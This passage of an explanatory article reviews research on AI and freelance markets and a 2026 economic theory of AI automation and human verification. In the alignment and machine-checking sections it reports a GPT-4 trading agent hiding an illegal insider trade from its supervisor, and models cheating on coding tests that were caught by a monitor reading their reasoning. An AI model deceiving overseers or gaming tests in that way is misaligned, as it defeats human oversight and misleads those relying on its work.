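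Their other tests are more convincing. Freelancers with strong profiles had always won more contracts than those with weak ones, but by the final year that advantage had shrunk by 10.3% more in the most exposed field than in unexposed ones. Work also moved toward cheaper freelancers. The gap in contracts between the more expensive half and the cheaper half changed by 7.9% in the cheaper half's favor. If clients had treated a high price as a sign of quality, work should have moved toward more expensive freelancers. But the shift toward cheaper ones is clear only in the final year. Over the whole period it was 3.2% and could have been due to chance.

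This study has some of the same weaknesses as Hui's. Siddiq and Zhang saw profiles and hourly rates only once, in March 2026. Freelancers won no contracts in 52% of the quarterly records, and the outcome is another substitute for a logarithm, so Chen and Roth's warning applies again. The exposure scores cover only language models. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* lists logo design among the fields with a score of zero, but Hui and his co-authors found that image generators had reduced work in design. Counting designers as unexposed probably makes the estimated effects too small.

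If the finding holds, it resembles what Hui found on eBay, where buyers paid a smaller premium for badged sellers once the site promised refunds. If clients expect acceptable work from almost anyone with a chatbot, they have less reason to pay extra for a freelancer with a good reputation.

### Beginners

Other evidence suggests that AI hurts beginners more than experienced workers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes a study by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell most for short jobs in writing and translation, which AI can replace. In work that AI complements, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Research on ordinary employment, reviewed in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), also finds that experienced workers have kept their jobs, while younger workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse.

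These results can be consistent with Hui's. Experience is worth less when AI does most of a task well, and an expensive copy editor then has more to lose than a cheap one. If AI does only the easy parts, clients have little use for beginners but still need experienced freelancers for the rest.

Hasan heard about both situations when he interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Of the 30, 21 used generative AI and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, but 11 of those 16 thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners or people in other fields. One said that his community's unwritten minimum of five dollars for a logo had fallen to between one and three, which he blamed first on inexperienced newcomers and then on design templates and AI. Another said that clients offer her less because "I can do this with AI, too." Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly,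 and most were students, so the interviews show how prices can fall but not how often. A web developer described the opposite case, saying that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it.

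## The 2026 theory of automation and human checking

On his Olin Business School page, Hui writes that AI lowers the cost of production "but not necessarily the cost of verification," or checking whether the work done is what was intended. A chatbot can draft a contract in a minute, but a lawyer may still need an hour to read it.

In February 2026, Hui, Christian Catalini, a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Jane Wu of UCLA built a theory of the whole economy on that difference. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that once AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can do most work cheaply, growth will depend on how much of that work people can afford to check. Hui and Catalini had written a 2017 paper together on startup investors. Hui has also written papers with Catherine Tucker of MIT on blockchains,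 which are shared digital records that no single organization controls. The 2026 paper discusses using such records to prove what an AI agent did.

### Two costs and four kinds of task

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks and gives each task two costs. One is the cost of having an agent do it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

More chips or more data make every task cheaper to automate. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

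cost to verify = checker's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ checker's experience

The time in this formula is how long a mistake could stay hidden while the checker is answerable for it. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while a venture capitalist waits years to learn whether an investment was good. Experience lowers the cost because a veteran can often tell early how things will turn out.

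A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than the wage of a person doing it. The firm checks the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay. These two tests sort all tasks into four zones. The table below uses invented tasks and costs, with a wage of $100 a task and a verification budget of $30.

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
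| Matching invoices to payments | $1 | $3 | Safe industrial |
| Choosing a pension fund's investments for 20 years | $5 | $400 | Runaway risk |
| Repairing a leaking pipe | $600 | $10 | Human artisan |
| Settling a feud between the owners of a family firm | $900 | $500 | Pure tacit |

A real firm would budget more for checking a pension fund than an invoice, but the basic model uses the same checking budget for every task. The authors worry about the pension fund, where the firm saves $95 by using the agent but nobody can afford to check whether the agent's choices were good.

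The same tests produce the paper's two summary measures. Suppose an economy has ten tasks of equal size. Agents can do six of them for less than the wage, people can afford to check five, and four tasks pass both tests. Then

measurability gap = 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points

verifiable share = 40%

Agents do two of the ten tasks unchecked, which is 20% of the economy and twice the gap. The gap understates the unchecked share because it also subtracts a fifth checkable task that agents don't do, like the leaking pipe. The authors acknowledge this and show that the two figures converge as agents become able to do nearly everything.

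### Does checking limit growth?

Agents' work counts toward output only if people can verify it, and the model combines it with human judgment:

effective labor = (human judgment)^(1−α) × (human routine work + verifiable share × agent labor)^α

This limit is weaker than the paper suggests when it calls verification the binding constraint on growth. With α at one half and human judgment fixed, a hundredfold rise in the second bracket still raises effective labor tenfold. The verifiable share also depends on the cost of one check and not on the number of checks, so checkers don't have to work any longer when there are a hundred times as many agents. The paper notes that someone who can judge one agent's output cannot judge a hundred at once, but its core equations leave this problem out.

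Human routine work, meanwhile, counts in full without any checking. This assumption is surprising because Hui, who co-wrote the paper, spent years measuring what eBay sellers do when buyers can't see them.

### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become more expensive because automation wears away the experience that checkers need. In what they call the missing junior loop, firms give entry-level work to agents, and fewer beginners get the practice that would have made them experts. In the model,

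long-run experience = (time in routine work + time in practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades

If people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, and experience fades by 10% a year, their stock of experience settles at 6. If routine work falls to a tenth of their time, the stock settles at 2, and every check costs three times as much. Moving the freed time into practice would bring the stock back to 6, but someone has to pay for training that people used to get through routine work.

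As evidence, the authors cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's 2025 finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. This is consistent with the first part of the theory, but nobody will know for years whether the fall in employment leads to a shortage of experts.

The equation also leaves out what people learn by checking. It implies that a junior who spends a year reviewing agents' work under supervision gains no experience unless that year counts as practice, yet the authors recommend this kind of training.

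Experts face a different problem, the codifier's curse. Each time a senior lawyer corrects a contract drafted by AI, the correction becomes training data that helps make the lawyer unnecessary for the next system. If one lawyer refused, little would change, because a rival with similar experience would take the paid work.

In an extension of the model, experts may also become too expensive, because wages rise faster than experience and the best checkers cost more per check even though they work faster. Taken literally, this reverses the earlier result, since a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. The confusion seems to arise because the model uses the same symbol for one expert's experience and for society's total stock of experience.

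### Alignment as upkeep

Alignment is the degree to which agents do what people intended, which the model scores from 0 to 1. The authors treat it as something that people have to maintain. For a steady amount of oversight it settles at

alignment = oversight time ÷ (oversight time + drift sensitivity × measurability gap)

With a gap of 0.4 and a drift sensitivity of 1, devoting 10% of human time to oversight holds alignment at 0.2, and devoting 50% holds it at 0.56. Without oversight, alignment decays toward zero. The reasoning is that agents pursue whatever earns a good score, and people can't correct behavior they don't check.

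The paper supports this with laboratory experiments, including one in which a trading agent built on GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor. These experiments show that agents can depart from people's wishes, but not that alignment decays over time at a rate set by the gap. The paper also gives no estimate of the drift sensitivity. The formula gives an odd result when the gap is zero. If agents did half of all tasks and people could check only the other half, nobody would be checking the agents' work, but the model would predict no drift.

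### Who pays for unchecked work

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The authors describe unchecked work by misaligned agents as a "Trojan Horse" externality, because it looks like useful output:

harmful work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labor

For this formula, they treat the verifiable share as a fraction of the work agents actually do. With 1,000 units of agent labor, alignment of 0.9 and 60% of the work verified, 40 units are harmful. Their examples include tutoring software that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers, and an investment fund whose steady returns hide the risk of a collapse. Enough work like this produces what they call a hollow economy, with high output on paper and little benefit to people.

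Firms skip checks because they bear only part of the resulting harm. Suppose a check costs $30 and prevents $100 of expected harm, of which the firm would have to pay $20. Skipping the check saves the firm a net $10 but costs everyone else $80. Adverse selection worsens the problem because buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work.

If the firm were liable for the full $100, it would pay for the check. Liability is therefore one of the paper's main remedies, backed by compulsory insurance or financial reserves for agents above a certain level of autonomy. Insurers would first need standard incident reports and records of what agents had done. Hui and his coauthors warn that private insurers may be unable to cover systems close to AGI at all, but a small insurance market has already begun. They report that in February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured agent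 after certification that included simulated attacks.

They also want governments to pay for things that benefit everyone but no single firm would fund: registries of AI failures, shared tests, independent experts who look for flaws, and simulators where people can practice work that agents have taken over. They say developers should design agents to act cautiously when nobody can check them.

The authors expect both insurance and proof of origin to become more valuable. In Hui's eBay research, refunds partly replaced badges, which suggests that one of these may partly replace the other.

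Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, presented these proposals at a town hall on AI and work that California state senator Josh Becker held on July 16, 2026. She asked for public funding of verification, liability for unchecked output, and apprenticeships in checking. Her slides describe the 16% figure as a fall in early-career hiring, but in the paper it is a fall in employment.

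### When machines do the checking

Catalini and colleagues call their predictions testable but do not test the main ones. They do not measure the cost of verification or the gap. They also leave for a later version the full mathematics of several extensions, including the one on why markets underpay for checking. The most obvious challenge to the theory is that AI may also make checking cheap.

In mathematics, computers already do much of the checking. A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof step by step and rejects it if any step fails. A person then needs only to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Hui and his coauthors accept this and classify proofs and protein folding as "easy verification," where people can test an answer without knowing how the AI found it.

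They also relabel any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as execution. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any checking that a machine takes over no longer counts as human checking, and whatever remains is expensive more or less by definition. The important question is how much remains, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

They argue that an AI checking another AI may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 5% of tasks wrong and a second AI catches 90% of the errors. Only 0.5% of tasks contain an undetected error. If the two systems had similar training and the checker catches just 20% of the errors, 4% of tasks do, and the firm may believe it is safe. In the model, this risk is a penalty that speeds up drift. The authors assume the penalty is large but do not measure it.

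They also advise firms to check agents with different kinds of models, so they accept that AI checkers can be useful. A 2025 study they cite, by Baker and colleagues, supports this. In it, AI models learned to cheat on coding tests instead of fixing the code, and the researchers caught the cheating by having a second model read the first one's reasoning.

The effects the theory predicts should appear first in software, because agents already write so much of it. MIT Sloan describes reviewers who check AI-written code line by line and fall behind, so the code often ships anyway. The paper also cites Google Cloud's 2024 and 2025 DORA reports on software development, which link greater use of AI to higher perceived productivity but less stable software delivery. The theory would predict this pattern, but the association does not show that too little checking caused it.

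### "Theory slop" and other objections

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*, on March 2, 2026. Clark (2026) called it "fun" and took its warnings seriously, but asked in a side note whether it was "theory slop." Parts of it read to him like AI-generated text, especially the economic theory, which seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument, though he added that "there's no real way to know."

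The paper includes reading instructions for AI systems that summarize it, and a footnote in hexadecimal code that decodes to "Please don't turn us into paperclips!" The joke refers to a thought experiment about an AI that harms everyone by pursuing one trivial goal.

A Substack blogger turned Clark's question into an objection. *Theory Slop*, a post drafted with Claude after conversations with other chatbots, argues that AI as capable as the authors describe would not need people to check it. That confuses ability with intent, since a very capable agent may still do something its owner did not want. But the objection does point to a tension in the theory, because the authors expect AI to measure more and more of what only people can judge today, and if it does, checking should eventually get cheaper too.

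The blogger also points out that lawyers, doctors and engineers already sign for their work and would ruin themselves by using unchecked AI. The authors largely agree. They expect firms to pay for expert checks where liability is high, as in medicine and finance, and to skip them where it is low. Their abstract calls unverified deployment "privately rational" without mentioning that condition.

The blogger is right that the paper doesn't cite Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory. That theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, explains how one bad step can ruin a whole product. But the blogger is wrong to call it the paper's central mechanism, because in the paper's formula, more of one kind of labor can partly make up for a shortage of the other. A stricter formula would have suited the paper's argument better.

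The blogger also alleges that the authors didn't check their citations, but misses a clear example. The paper cites Hui's own Upwork study as evidence of reduced demand for freelance "writing and coding." That study measured writing and image work and included programmers in its comparison group.

Rival economic theories pose a more serious challenge. In *We won't be missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, including human checking. Output then grows with computing power, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Catalini and colleagues reply that unchecked agents would waste resources instead of adding to growth. Their model guarantees that result because, in it, unchecked work adds nothing to output even when the work is perfect. If most unchecked work turns out to be good, Restrepo's account looks more plausible.

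Daron Acemoglu doubts that the gains will be large. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, also from 2025, he estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. He made that estimate before today's agents existed, but his reason, that AI struggles to learn a task when nobody can measure success, is similar to the theory's.

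### Hui's views and Catalini's

It is hard to tell how much of the paper reflects Hui's own thinking. Another MIT Sloan article presents the two cost curves as Catalini's model, and Catalini has been its main public advocate. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he said that it is "mostly cope" for people to count on taste or judgment to protect their jobs. He predicted that machines would match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade, and that people would eventually need brain-computer interfaces to keep up. He agreed that software is a special case because its feedback is so fast, but he expects law, finance and medicine to follow. On his Olin page, Hui makes none of these forecasts and says only that he studies how the difference between producing and verifying affects expertise, demand for labor and the way platforms govern themselves.

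The contrast is clearest on blockchains. The joint paper calls them "an excellent technology" for sharing records of AI failures, and recommends open blockchain networks for payments between agents. *AI just gave you superpowers*, an interview with Catalini from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in the industry, raises the possibility that crypto will become essential for identity and trust. Catalini has also worked in the industry. The biography for his 2026 webinar, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, lists him as a co-creator of Diem, the digital currency that Facebook proposed under the name Libra, and a co-founder of the payments company Lightspark. Hui treats the matter as an open question, writing that he studies when decentralized records can support trade and reduce dependence on intermediaries, and when they concentrate control in new hands.
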